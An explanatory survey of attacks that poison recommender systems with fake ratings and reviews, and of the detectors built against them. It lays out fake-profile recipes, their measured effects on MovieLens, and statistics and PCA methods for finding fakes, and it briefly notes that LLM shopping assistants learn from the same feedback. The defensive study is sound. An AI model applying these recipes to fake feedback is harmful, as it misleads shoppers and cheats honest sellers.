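# Manipulating user feedback to bias product recommendations, and how to defend against it

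## How recommenders learn from feedback and what an attacker can control

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which products, films or articles to show each person. It learns mostly from feedback signals, which are user actions that the system records as evidence of preference, such as ratings, clicks, purchases, written reviews and thumbs-ups. Anyone who can produce enough of these signals can change what other people see. Researchers have studied how many signals this takes and how to prevent it since the early 2000s.

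Suppose a seller has a mediocre kettle and wants an online shop to show it to more people. The seller cannot edit the shop's code or database, and can only browse, buy, rate and review through customer accounts, whether one or a few hundred. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the ordinary commercial version, in which a company pays many strangers a small fee per rating to praise its own products or criticize a competitor's.

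Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) point out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that a recommender is designed to let unknown outsiders change how it behaves. In most computer systems, an outsider could do that only after breaking in. A shop can't lock strangers out of its recommender, so it has to decide whose signals to trust and how much.

### The feedback loop

A recommender logs what people do, trains a model on the log, and uses the model to rank products for each person. People then act on that ranking, and their actions go into the next log. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this cycle and its main consequence, that a bias entering at one point accumulates from one round to the next.

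The kettle shows how fake signals can attract genuine ones. If it ranks so low that only ten people a day see it, and 3% of them click, it gets about one click every three days. If fake signals lift it to a position where a thousand people a day see it, the same click rate brings about thirty clicks a day, all from real customers with real histories. Those clicks would remain in the log even if the shop then deleted every fake account.

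Some of the evidence for how strong this effect is outside a toy example comes from simulation. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated users over repeated rounds of recommendation to study how a bias towards popular items grows. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reports that in such simulations popular items become more popular and unpopular ones less so. But simulated users follow rules the researcher wrote, so experiments on people are stronger evidence here.

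*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) is the best-known experiment on how existing ratings affect later ones. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly altered the scores of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. Artificially raising a comment's score made positive ratings 32% more likely and increased its final rating by 25% on average. Artificially lowering a score did not have a similar snowball effect, because other users corrected it. Because the changes were random, differences in comment quality can't explain these results. They suggest that an attacker can start a lasting rise in ratings with false positive feedback, but largely can't start a lasting fall with false negative feedback. This may not apply equally to product purchases, which cost money, while voting on a comment is free.

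A recommender's own predictions can similarly influence users' ratings. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes an experiment by Cosley and colleagues, who wrote *Is seeing believing?*, in which people who saw a manipulated predicted rating tended to rate the item closer to that prediction. They may have changed their minds or only conformed in what they typed, but the effect on the next round of training is the same because the model receives only the typed ratings.

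The feedback loop can also weaken an attack, because disappointed buyers leave low ratings and new genuine data dilutes the fake data. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that most research measures an attack's immediate effect, so little is known about how long a successful attack lasts.

Explicit feedback is what users say they think, as in ratings and reviews. Implicit feedback is what the system infers about their preferences from behaviour such as clicks, views and purchases. Burke and colleagues observe that behaviour on a website gives no clear negative signal, since a page that gets less attention than another wasn't necessarily disliked. A buyer who hates the kettle can pull its score back down with a low star rating, but in a system that learns from clicks, that buyer's click still counts in the kettle's favour. To fake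 implicit feedback, an attacker has to write software that moves through the site as an interested person would, rather than just assign a score to a page.

### Four kinds of recommender

How widely false feedback affects recommendations depends on how the model uses it. Neighbour methods and matrix factorisation, explained in the next three paragraphs, are both forms of collaborative filtering. They predict what one user will like from the recorded preferences of many users.

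To predict how Alice would rate a product, a user-to-user recommender finds people whose past ratings resemble hers, called her neighbours. It starts from Alice's average rating and adds a weighted average of how far her neighbours rated the product above or below their own averages, with more weight for more similar neighbours. If Alice's average is 3.5, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 rated the kettle one point above average, and a neighbour with similarity 0.6 rated it half a point below, the prediction is 3.5 + (0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 3.9. An account influences Alice's recommendations by resembling her, so a fake profile, an account whose feedback someone made up to influence the recommender, usually rates other products besides the one it promotes. These other products, called filler items, make the profile look like a real user.

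An item-to-item recommender compares products instead of people. Two products count as similar if the same users rated them in similar ways. The recommender predicts Alice's rating of the kettle by averaging her own ratings of similar products, weighted by their similarity to the kettle. If she gave 5 to a product with similarity 0.8 and 2 to one with similarity 0.4, the prediction is (0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 2) / 1.2 = 4.0. An attacker cannot change Alice's ratings, but can use fake profiles to change which products look similar. Even then, the fake profiles supply only part of the ratings behind any comparison, as *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) explains.

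Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If Alice's list is (1.2, 0.5) and the kettle's is (3, 1), the prediction is 1.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.1. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the recorded ratings, typically by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Each fake rating of the kettle adds a term to that sum and so influences the kettle's numbers. Everyone's prediction for the kettle uses those numbers, so the fake ratings can affect even shoppers who have never rated a product in common with any fake profile. Many newer recommenders replace the multiplication with a neural network but still learn from the same kind of log.

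A language model can also suggest products in conversation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such a shopping assistant needs extra training on brands, product categories and buying behaviour, plus a connection to the shop's own product systems. Amazon's assistant Rufus, which summarised reviews and suggested purchases, had 300 million users in 2025, and in May 2026 Amazon replaced it with one that answers from the main search bar, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push*. Feedback can reach an assistant in several ways. The assistant may read customer reviews while it composes an answer. It may use the shopper's own history, as Amazon's new assistant does. Its developers may also train it on what earlier shoppers did. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trained agents on real logs, rewarding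 them for recommendations that matched actual purchases and turning shoppers' remarks during the conversation into word-by-word corrections. General-purpose chatbots learn from thumbs-up ratings through preference tuning, which trains a model to produce more of the responses that people rated well.

### The attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget

Security researchers call this kind of attack "poisoning", which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Older papers on recommenders call it "shilling" or "profile injection".

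The kettle seller's goal is promotion, which means getting the target item recommended more often. Demotion means getting an item, usually a competitor's product, recommended less often. An attacker may also want to do general damage by making recommendations worse for everyone, so that people stop trusting the service. Wang and colleagues associate promotion and demotion with individual vendors and general damage with rival platforms. Real aims can be more specific than these categories. For example, a seller may care only about shoppers who are already looking at kettles, and may gain little from being recommended if three better kettles are listed just above theirs.

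Attackers differ in how much they know about the recommender. The usual terms are white-box for an attacker who knows the algorithm, its parameters and all the recorded data, black-box for one who knows none of these, and grey-box for one in between. Papers use these terms inconsistently, though. Nguyen and colleagues say a black-box attacker knows nothing about users' past behaviour. *IndirectAD* (2025) also calls its attacker black-box, but assumes that the attacker has part of the training data, on the grounds that Amazon, the games shop Steam and others have published some of theirs. It is worth checking what each attacker is assumed to know before comparing the reported results of two attacks. Some useful knowledge is easy to get, since many sites display the average rating of every product and anyone can find out which books are best-sellers. An attacker can also learn by making small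 changes and watching how the recommender responds.

Most of the research assumes the attacker has the same access as the kettle seller, who can open accounts and use them. Lam and Riedl explicitly exclude password cracking, bribery and attacks that knock the service offline.

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) defines the attack budget as the number of fake profiles the attacker can create and the number of items each profile interacts with. Both take effort, which Mobasher and colleagues divide into gathering information and carrying out the attack. They argue that the second matters even when the attack is automated, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds up a profile. CAPTCHAs add to that effort.

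Papers often state the attacker's budget as a share of all users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), for instance, sets fake users at 1% by default. On MovieLens 100K, a standard research dataset of film ratings from 943 users, that is about nine accounts. On Rufus, which has 300 million users, it would be three million. A low percentage also doesn't mean that the accounts would survive on a working platform. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that its experiments study what poisoned data does under a low budget and don't test the attack against a platform's full set of anti-abuse measures.

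### What feedback manipulation is not

A seller who rewrites the kettle's description to influence the recommender is manipulating content rather than feedback. A false description resembles the misleading keywords that web authors once used to manipulate search engines. Burke and colleagues suggest that a recommender can be protected against false content by also using users' opinions of the item, but this doesn't help when those opinions are fake. The distinction is less clear with language models, because a review is both a customer's feedback and text that the model reads. It still counts as feedback here because it enters the system as a customer's opinion.

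The other case is harder to distinguish from an attack. If most of the shop's customers sincerely love the mediocre kettle, a recommender that promotes it is working correctly. But the log might look the same as it would after an attack, with a great many accounts giving five stars to a product that experts consider ordinary. The difference is whether the ratings are sincere, which can't be determined from the ratings alone. Tastes also change with seasons and fashions, so a filter that looks for unusual behaviour will sometimes mistake real users for fake ones, as Nguyen and colleagues warn.

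### Two measures of success

Prediction shift is the target item's predicted rating after an attack minus its predicted rating before the attack, averaged over real users. Top-N exposure is how often the target item appears among the first N recommendations that real users see. The two measures can give very different results for the same attack. In the following example, four shoppers each see three recommendations, and the attack changes only the kettle's scores.

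| Shopper | Kettle's predicted rating before | After | Score of the shopper's third-placed product | Kettle in the top 3 after the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | No |
| Ben | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | No |
| Cleo | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Dev | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | No |

The prediction shift is (1.6 + 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 1.05 stars. Top-3 exposure rises from zero to one shopper in four. That shopper is Cleo, whose prediction moved least, so a weaker attack that added only 0.4 to everyone's prediction would have produced the same exposure.

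An attack can change a product's predicted rating without moving the product into the part of the list that shoppers look at. Half of the 137,991 recommendation searches that Lam and Riedl examined on the film site MovieLens ended within the first 40 items. Mobasher and colleagues note that an attack can also raise other products along with the target, in which case the target gains nothing in rank. Prediction shift is still the right measure where a site shows a predicted rating next to a product the shopper has looked up. For a shop that mainly shows lists, exposure is closer to what the seller is paying for.

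A recommendation doesn't guarantee a sale. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports that shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* cites Amazon's own figure that customers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but people who consult a shopping assistant may well have been closer to buying already.

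Burke and colleagues propose judging an attack by its payoff, meaning how much it raises the expected value of the recommendations to the attacker. If the kettle earns five dollars a sale and the extra exposure brings ten more sales, the attack is worth fifty dollars, so a seller who bought a hundred fake accounts at a dollar each would lose money. Real figures are scarce, and Wang and colleagues list the relation between an attack's cost and its economic return as an open question.

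## Fake rating profiles against early recommenders, 2001 to 2007

In June 2001 Sony Pictures admitted that it had invented a film critic, David Manning of The Ridgefield Press. Its advertisements had quoted his glowing reviews. The Ridgefield Press, a small weekly newspaper in Connecticut, had no film critic and didn't know that anyone was using its name, according to ABC News' *Movie Notes* (2001). Lam and Riedl cite the case as an example of a company making up recommendations to sell its products, although Sony's fake quotes never passed through a recommender.

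In December 2002, Amazon's page for a Christian book by the broadcaster Pat Robertson included a gay sex manual in its automatic list of other items that the same customers had shopped for. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* reports that Amazon deleted the list and investigated. The company later said that the pairing had not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items. This was a prank, and nobody seems to have made money from it, but a seller would have wanted the same control over the list.

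Neither case shows how often people faked ratings for profit. A longtime MovieLens user was convinced that people often did so for new films, and this suspicion partly motivated Lam and Riedl's study. They looked hard for signs of it in the site's data and found none. Research from these years therefore measures what attackers could do to a recommender, which may be quite different from what they were doing.

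### How copied profiles change a prediction

Michael O'Mahony, Neil Hurley and Guenole Silvestre published the first attacks on collaborative filtering in 2002. They argued that researchers who compared recommendation algorithms had overlooked how well each one coped with malicious users. Their longer analysis, *Collaborative Recommendation* (2004), written with Nicholas Kushmerick, set out a mathematical framework and compared its predictions with experiments. It distinguished robustness, which compares the whole system's performance before and after an attack, from stability, which concerns how far the attack moves the target item's predicted ratings. A system can be robust in this sense even if the attack moves the target item's ratings as far as the attacker wanted.

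They attacked the user-to-user recommender. In symbols, its prediction for user u and item i is

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) × [r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u,v)|

Here r̄(u) is the user's average rating, r(v,i) is neighbour v's rating of the item, r̄(v) is that neighbour's average rating, and w(u,v) is the similarity between the user and the neighbour. Both sums run over the neighbours who have rated the item. The similarity is usually a Pearson correlation, which is +1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together across the products they have both rated, and −1 when one person's ratings rise as the other's fall.

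An attacker can set r(v,i) to the maximum in every fake profile without any effort. The hard part is making w(u,v) high enough.

Burke and colleagues illustrate this with a small bookshop in which ratings run from 0 to 1. Eve has written a book, Item6, and wants the shop to recommend it. Seven real customers have rated it, all at 0.2 or below. Eve adds five fake profiles that repeat the ratings of existing customers and give her book 1.0. The table shows Alice, along with her nearest real neighbour and the two fake profiles closest to her.

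| Profile | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item6 (Eve's book) | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| User3 (real) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Attack1 (fake) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Attack4 (fake) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the example copies the rating of Alice's nearest neighbour. Before the attack, that neighbour is User3, and the predicted score for Eve's book is 0.0. After the attack, it is Attack1, and the prediction is 1.0. The full formula with a single neighbour gives almost the same result, a rise from 0.16 to 0.92. Using three neighbours does not help much either. Before the attack, Alice's three nearest neighbours had rated the book 0.0, 0.2 and 0.2. Afterwards, two of the three are fakes that rated it 1.0.

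Attack1 works so well because it repeats Alice's own ratings exactly. Burke and colleagues call this a perfect knowledge attack and doubt that a real attacker could carry one out, since a shop doesn't normally publish its customers' profiles. Much of the later research looked for attacks that needed less information.

### Five ways to write a fake profile

Researchers designed five attacks by hand in these years. The attacks differ in which products a fake profile rates besides the target, what scores it gives them, and what the attacker must know beforehand. All five promote the target by giving it the highest possible score, and an attacker can demote it instead by giving it the lowest.

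| Attack | Other products in the profile, and their scores | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Filler items with random scores centred on the average of all ratings in the system | That one overall average |
| Average | Filler items with random scores centred on each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few best-sellers with the highest score, plus filler items scored as in the random attack | Which products are popular, and the overall average |
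| Consistency | One person's favourites with the highest score, plus filler items with low or varying scores | What that person likes |
| Segment | Products that a chosen group likes, with the highest score, plus filler items with the lowest | What that group likes |

The average attack makes a fake profile look like a customer with ordinary tastes, who agrees a little with nearly everyone. The attacker has to do more research as the number of filler items grows. However, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that the attack can succeed with a small set of filler items, whereas the random attack usually has to rate everything in the catalogue.

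The bandwagon attack relies on a few best-sellers collecting a large share of all ratings. A fake profile that includes *The Da Vinci Code*, an example from Mobasher and colleagues, has a product in common with a great many readers. In the bookshop example this attack does even better than the copied profiles, partly because some of the bandwagon profiles share only two products with Alice, and a correlation over two products is always +1 or −1 if it is defined. Working recommenders guard against such chance matches. The version that Lam and Riedl tested multiplied a correlation by n/50 when two people had only n products in common, and it ignored any neighbour below 0.1. A perfect match over two products counted as 0.04 and was therefore ignored, so a practical bandwagon attack needs a longer list of best-sellers.

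Williams and colleagues found the bandwagon attack nearly as effective as the average attack against user-to-user systems, even with more realistic profiles. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, also found that attacks could succeed when the attacker knew little about the ratings. Hiding products' average scores would therefore have given a shop limited protection.

Burke and colleagues first conceived the segment attack as a way to promote one book and demote its rivals at the same time. But they saw that if Eve's profiles gave low scores to other romance novels, they would no longer resemble the profiles of romance readers, the people she wants to reach. Mobasher and colleagues dropped the demotion and kept the idea of targeting a group.

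### What a hundred fake users did to MovieLens

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on 999,799 one-to-five-star ratings that 7,463 MovieLens users had given to 3,404 films. They picked 22 target films that had between zero and 2,654 ratings each. Each run added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Every fake user gave all 22 targets five stars to promote them or one star to demote them, and also rated every other film in the system. The 24 runs covered every combination of two attacks, two aims, three sizes and two kinds of recommender.

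They measured exposure as the average number of target films among a user's first 40 recommendations. An attack can lift many films to the same predicted score, so they counted ties fractionally. If three films tied for the last two places, each counted as two-thirds of an appearance. The next table gives their results for 100 fake users, with prediction shift in stars.

| Attack | Prediction shift, user-to-user | Top-40 exposure, user-to-user | Prediction shift, item-to-item | Top-40 exposure, item-to-item |
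|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, promotion | +0.83 | +1,649% | +0.07 | +229% |
| Average, promotion | +1.30 | +1,918% | +0.47 | +117% |
| Random, demotion | −0.76 | −32% | +0.09 | +333% |
| Average, demotion | −0.96 | −75% | −0.36 | −71% |

Before any attack, the average user-to-user list of 40 films contained 0.57 target films. The attack raised that by 1,918%, to about 11.5, or more than a quarter of the list. The same attack raised the average for item-to-item lists only from 0.24 to about 0.52. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to prefer item-to-item systems, whose recommendations were at least as good in many domains.

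Most of the damage came from the first few accounts. On the user-to-user system, 25 average profiles, a third of one percent of the users, raised exposure by 1,286% and predicted ratings by 1.03 stars. Using 100 profiles instead of 25 raised predicted ratings by only another quarter of a star. To stop such an attack by limiting fake accounts, a site would have had to catch nearly all of them. On the item-to-item system, adding more average profiles led to a smaller gain in exposure, 117% with 100 profiles compared with 158% with 25, although predicted ratings kept climbing.

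One reviewer of the paper suspected that the user-to-user system was vulnerable because it used only 20 neighbours, so a few fake profiles could easily crowd out real ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the runs with 500 neighbours, and the results barely changed. Overall, the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate.

In the user-to-user system, films with few existing ratings were much easier to promote than others. The number of ratings a film already had accounted for about 87% of the variation in how much exposure the 100 average profiles gained for it. Lam and Riedl found no sign that disagreement among real users about a film made a difference. The effect of few ratings is a problem for shops, because every new product starts with few ratings and is often the one its seller most wants to promote. Lam and Riedl suggested starting new items off with ratings from critics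 or trusted volunteers.

### The demotion attack that backfired

The random demotion attack backfired against the item-to-item system. Fake users gave the 22 films one star each, and the system then recommended those films 146% more often with 25 fake users, 204% more often with 50, and 333% more often with 100.

Lam and Riedl were unsure why the attack backfired. In small examples, lowering an item's prediction for one user of an item-to-item system sometimes raised it for another, which they thought might explain the result. Since they didn't establish the cause, the backfire isn't a reliable defence. The average attack, which differed only in the scores it gave to the filler items, cut exposure on the same system by 71%.

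The measure O'Mahony and colleagues had used earlier would not have shown this difference. It was the share of predictions that failed to reach the end of the scale, which for demotion is one star. By that measure, the random and average demotion attacks on the item-to-item system were equally successful, at 0.954 each. An item-to-item system seldom predicts one or five stars, so the measure hardly changed regardless of how an attack affected the recommendations.

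### Whether the operator would have noticed

Many operators track mean absolute error, the average gap between the ratings a system predicts and the ratings people later give. Lam and Riedl expected that attacks would not be noticeable in this metric, and in all 24 runs it rose by no more than 0.023 stars. The rise was small because the attacks targeted 22 of 3,404 films, and accurate predictions for the rest outweighed the bad ones. MovieLens showed predictions in half-star steps, so its users would have been unlikely to notice the change.

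Still, they thought the evidence was too weak to say that error monitoring fails. A change of 0.023 is tiny to a film fan, but some of the increases in error they measured were as large as the improvements researchers call significant when comparing algorithms. An operator watching for a sudden jump might have caught some of the attacks, but couldn't have told from a rise in overall error which films or accounts to look at.

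These particular accounts would have been easy to find another way, by counting each user's ratings, without the statistical detectors that other researchers later built. The average real user in the data had rated about 134 films, while each fake user had rated all 3,404. Lam and Riedl pointed out this weakness themselves and had not tried to hide the profiles.

### Why the item-to-item system was harder to move

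To move an item-to-item system, an attacker has to change which films look similar. The usual measure of similarity between items i and j is the adjusted cosine,

s(i,j) = Σ [r(u,i) − r̄(u)] × [r(u,j) − r̄(u)] / √( Σ [r(u,i) − r̄(u)]² × Σ [r(u,j) − r̄(u)]² )

with each sum running over users. Each user who rated both items adds one product to the top line. The product is positive if that user scored both items above their own average or both below it, and negative if they scored one above and one below.

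In a random attack, a fake profile's ratings average about 3.6 stars, so its five-star rating of the target is 1.4 above average. Its rating of any given filler film is above average about as often as below. When these differences are multiplied by the target's 1.4 and added up over a hundred profiles, the positive and negative results roughly cancel, and the target ends up no more similar to one film than to another. In an average attack, a well-liked film with a mean of 4.3 gets ratings about 0.7 above the profile's average, so each fake profile adds around 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1 to the numerator of the similarity formula. That makes the target look slightly more like films that people generally enjoy, which may be why the average attack moved item-to-item predictions by 0.47 stars and the random attack by only 0.07.

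The copied profiles in Burke and colleagues' bookshop example fail for a similar reason. Eve gave her own book 1.0 but copied other people's mixed scores for everything else, so her book didn't become similar to anything Alice liked. Burke and colleagues note that the attack would make an item-to-item system less likely to recommend the book.

They designed the consistency attack to fix this. Eve's new profiles give 1.0 to her own book and to Item1, Item3 and Item4, which Alice likes, and give different scores to the rest. The similarity between Eve's book and Item1, Alice's favourite, rises from −0.78 to 0.77. If the shop ignores negative similarities, as most systems in these experiments did, Alice's predicted score for Eve's book rises from 0.54 to 0.77. But Eve must know what Alice likes and would need new profiles for each additional customer. Mobasher and colleagues, who renamed it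 the favorite item attack, considered it impractical for that reason.

### The segment attack

Sellers often know what a type of customer likes, even though they rarely know the tastes of a particular stranger. The segment attack uses this knowledge. To promote a horror film, a seller creates fake profiles that each give five stars to that film and to several famous horror films, and one star to the filler items.

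Much of the attack's effect comes from the one-star ratings, which lower the profile's average. Suppose a profile rates 50 films, giving five stars to the target and five well-known horror films and one star to 44 filler films. Its average is 1.48, so the target and the horror films are each 3.52 above average. Every such profile adds 3.52 × 3.52 ≈ 12.4 to the numerator of the similarity between the target and *Psycho*. For the target and a filler film, it adds 3.52 × (−0.48) ≈ −1.7. The target becomes more similar to the horror films and less similar to the rest of the catalogue. When the system then predicts a horror fan's rating for the target, it draws on that fan's high ratings of *Psycho* and *Jaws*.

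Mobasher and colleagues tested an attack aimed at horror fans on MovieLens 100K, using 50 target films. They defined horror fans as users who had given four or five stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. At an attack size of 1%, or about ten fake profiles, the target films appeared in horror fans' recommendation lists far more often than in other users' lists. An attack on a second segment, built around Harrison Ford's films, produced the same pattern. The horror attack was strongest on users who had liked three of the horror films, but it still had a strong effect on those who had liked only two.

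In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the same attack, again with about ten fake profiles, raised item-to-item predictions for horror fans by about 0.6 stars, enough to lift a film from the dataset's average of 3.6 to 4.2. Averaged over all users, the effect was unremarkable. An operator who tested a system by its average prediction shift could easily have concluded that it was safe, even though the people most likely to buy the film were receiving manipulated recommendations.

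This weakens Lam and Riedl's advice to prefer item-to-item systems but doesn't overturn it. Attacks still shifted the recommendations of an item-to-item system less than those of a user-to-user one, including among horror fans. But the item-to-item system was best at resisting attempts to promote a product to everybody, which few sellers need to do. The producer of a horror film gains little when the site recommends it to people who dislike horror, and those people might complain.

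Williams and colleagues also tested a recommender that sorted users into overlapping groups by taste and based its predictions on each group's pooled ratings, so no single profile fed directly into a recommendation. Small segment attacks shifted its predictions less than those of the item-to-item system. Above an attack size of about 5%, adding fake profiles had little more effect on its predictions, while item-to-item predictions kept rising.

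### How far the results carry over to a shop

An attack's size is usually given as the number of fake users as a percentage of the user base, which understates the effort Lam and Riedl's attack required. Its hundred fake users were only 1.3% of the user base, but each one rated 3,404 films. Together they entered about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given. Later versions needed fewer ratings because they used fewer filler items. However, Williams and colleagues chose the number of filler items that produced the largest shift for each combination of attack and recommender. An attacker who can't run trials on a private copy of the site would have to guess that number, so Williams and colleagues' results are closer to a best case for the attacker.

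An attacker could try to learn such things by experimenting on the live system, which Burke and colleagues call a probing attack. They argued that a shop shouldn't rely on keeping its algorithm secret, and that the practical question was whether it could make each probe take more effort than what Eve learned from it was worth. None of the experiments here measured that effort.

The data also made attacks easier in some ways. MovieLens 100K includes only people who had rated at least 20 films, so a fake profile had many ratings to match. Many customers of an ordinary shop have rated at most one or two products, and a user-to-user system can hardly find neighbours for them, whether real or fake. Rating a film on MovieLens is also free, while a shop can require a purchase before accepting a rating, which would make an attack with 340,000 ratings expensive.

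Finally, Lam and Riedl could count how many of the attacker's films appeared in a user's top 40 recommendations, but no real user saw those lists, so the experiments could not show whether an attack changed what people watched or bought.

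## Finding fake profiles in the data, 2005 to 2010

Lam and Riedl's fake users were easy to spot because each had rated all 3,404 films. Counting ratings doesn't expose a fake profile with only fifty, so from 2005 researchers looked for subtler signs. If a seller generates a hundred profiles with one program, the profiles have a lot in common, and all of them disagree with other customers about the same product.

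### How far a profile departs from the crowd

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir published one of the first detectors in 2005. According to Si and Li (2018), in *Shilling attacks against collaborative recommender systems*, it introduced two statistics for recognising fake profiles. One is the rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA, which Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, defines as

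RDMA(u) = (1 / n(u)) × Σ |r(u,i) − r̄(i)| / m(i)

Here n(u) is the number of products user u has rated, r(u,i) is the user's rating of product i, r̄(i) is that product's average rating, and m(i) is the number of ratings it has. Dividing by m(i) gives more weight to disagreements about products with few ratings, which are the easiest to promote.

Suppose the kettle seller from earlier creates a fake profile that rates three other products close to their averages.

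| Product | Average rating | Number of ratings | Honest customer | Fake profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 4.0 | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| Blender | 3.5 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Frying pan | 4.2 | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| Kettle | 2.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The honest customer's RDMA is (1.0/200 + 1.5/100 + 0.8/50 + 0.5/10) / 4 = 0.022. The fake profile's RDMA is (0/200 + 0.5/100 + 0.2/50 + 2.5/10) / 4 = 0.065, three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the kettle.

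But if the honest customer had loved the kettle and given it five stars, their RDMA would be 0.072, higher than the fake profile's. This is because RDMA measures unusual opinions, and the customer would have more of them.

The other statistic, DegSim, is a profile's average similarity to its closest neighbours, typically the nearest 25. A real person usually has a few close matches, and the remaining neighbours are less similar, while a fake profile may have dozens of close matches generated by the same program.

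Burke, Williams and colleagues added more statistics in 2006. One compares a profile's length with the average. Another, WDMA, squares m(i) in the RDMA formula, which gives rarely rated products even more weight. In the example, the fake profile's WDMA score is 4.6 times the honest customer's. Williams found WDMA the most informative of the statistics tested.

Si and Li report that Chirita's detector found random, average and bandwagon attacks, but not segment attacks. It also missed the love/hate attack, in which fake profiles give the target the lowest score and everything else the highest.

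### Looking for a particular recipe

Williams found that general statistics like these could not reliably separate fake profiles from those of eccentric but real users, especially when the profiles were short. The next step was to test each profile against a particular attack recipe. The software splits a profile into a suspected target and suspected filler items, choosing the split that best fits the recipe.

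In an average attack, each filler score should be close to that product's average. With the kettle as the suspected target, the fake profile's average squared gap on the other three products is (0² + 0.5² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.10. For the customer who sincerely loves the kettle, it is (1² + 1.5² + 0.8²) / 3 = 1.30. This customer had a more suspicious RDMA score than the fake, but the new statistic separates them correctly because real people also have opinions about the other products, which move their scores away from the averages.

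A different statistic is suited to detecting the segment attack. It is the average score of the suspected targets minus the average score of the filler items. A profile that gives five stars to a few horror films and one star to everything else has a difference of 4. A real user who gives some films five stars and the rest an average of 3.4 has a difference of 1.6.

Another check looks for many profiles that share a suspected target. A single profile may match an attack recipe by coincidence, as Williams points out, but if a thousand match it and all promote the same item, it probably isn't a coincidence.

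Burke, Williams and colleagues trained standard classifiers on these statistics to tell genuine profiles from fake ones, using labelled examples of each. They took the genuine examples from MovieLens, assuming nobody had attacked it, and generated the fake ones from the recipes. The best classifier overall found nearly all the fake profiles in a 1% average attack. Deleting the profiles it flagged left no measurable prediction shift for attacks smaller than 10% of the user base, and raised the recommender's average error by less than 0.05 stars.

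These are good results, but the fake profiles in the test followed the same recipes as those in the training data.

### Mehta's principal component method

Mehta (2007) wrote in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are really fake, and recall is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags. Mehta wanted a method that needed no labelled fakes, and had already outlined one with two colleagues in *Lies and propaganda* (2007).

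The method uses principal component analysis, or PCA, a standard technique for summarising a large table by its few strongest patterns. It works in five steps:

1. Rescale each user's ratings so that they average zero and have the same spread, and enter zero for products the user hasn't rated.
2. For each pair of users, multiply their rescaled ratings product by product and add up the results. This gives their covariance, apart from a constant factor. It is large when two people have rated many of the same products and agree about them.
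3. Find the strongest patterns in the table of covariances. These are the principal components, and each user gets a coordinate on each one that shows how closely that user follows the pattern.
4. Square each user's first three coordinates and add them up, which gives the squared distance from the origin.
5. Flag the users closest to the origin, up to a number chosen in advance.

In a small example, six accounts have each rated two horror films and two romances. After rescaling, two horror fans each have the ratings (1, 1, −1, −1) and two romance fans each have (−1, −1, 1, 1). Two fake profiles have random-looking ratings, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). The first component captures the strongest pattern, which is the split between horror and romance. The horror fans' coordinates on it are 0.5 and the romance fans' are −0.5. Both fakes' are zero, because each fake agrees with each fan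 on two films and disagrees on the other two. With so few accounts, the second component would describe the fakes, but a real site usually has enough shared tastes to fill the first three components.

Mehta reasoned that fake profiles are so alike that the analysis can treat them as redundant. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang later pointed out that the method also worked because the fake profiles contained filler items picked at random from the whole catalogue. On MovieLens 100K, two fake profiles with 50 random filler films each would share only about 1.5 of those films on average. Real users overlap far more because they mostly watch popular films. A fake profile therefore has a small covariance with nearly everyone, even if its scores correlate well on the few films it shares with them.

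The method performed very well against the standard attacks. Shams and Leith still used it as a benchmark for their own detector in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), and reported that it caught more than 90% of attacks across a range of attack sizes. As an alternative, Mehta and Nejdl tried sorting users into groups and deleting the group whose members were most alike, but this picked the wrong group about one time in five, which limited its recall to 80%.

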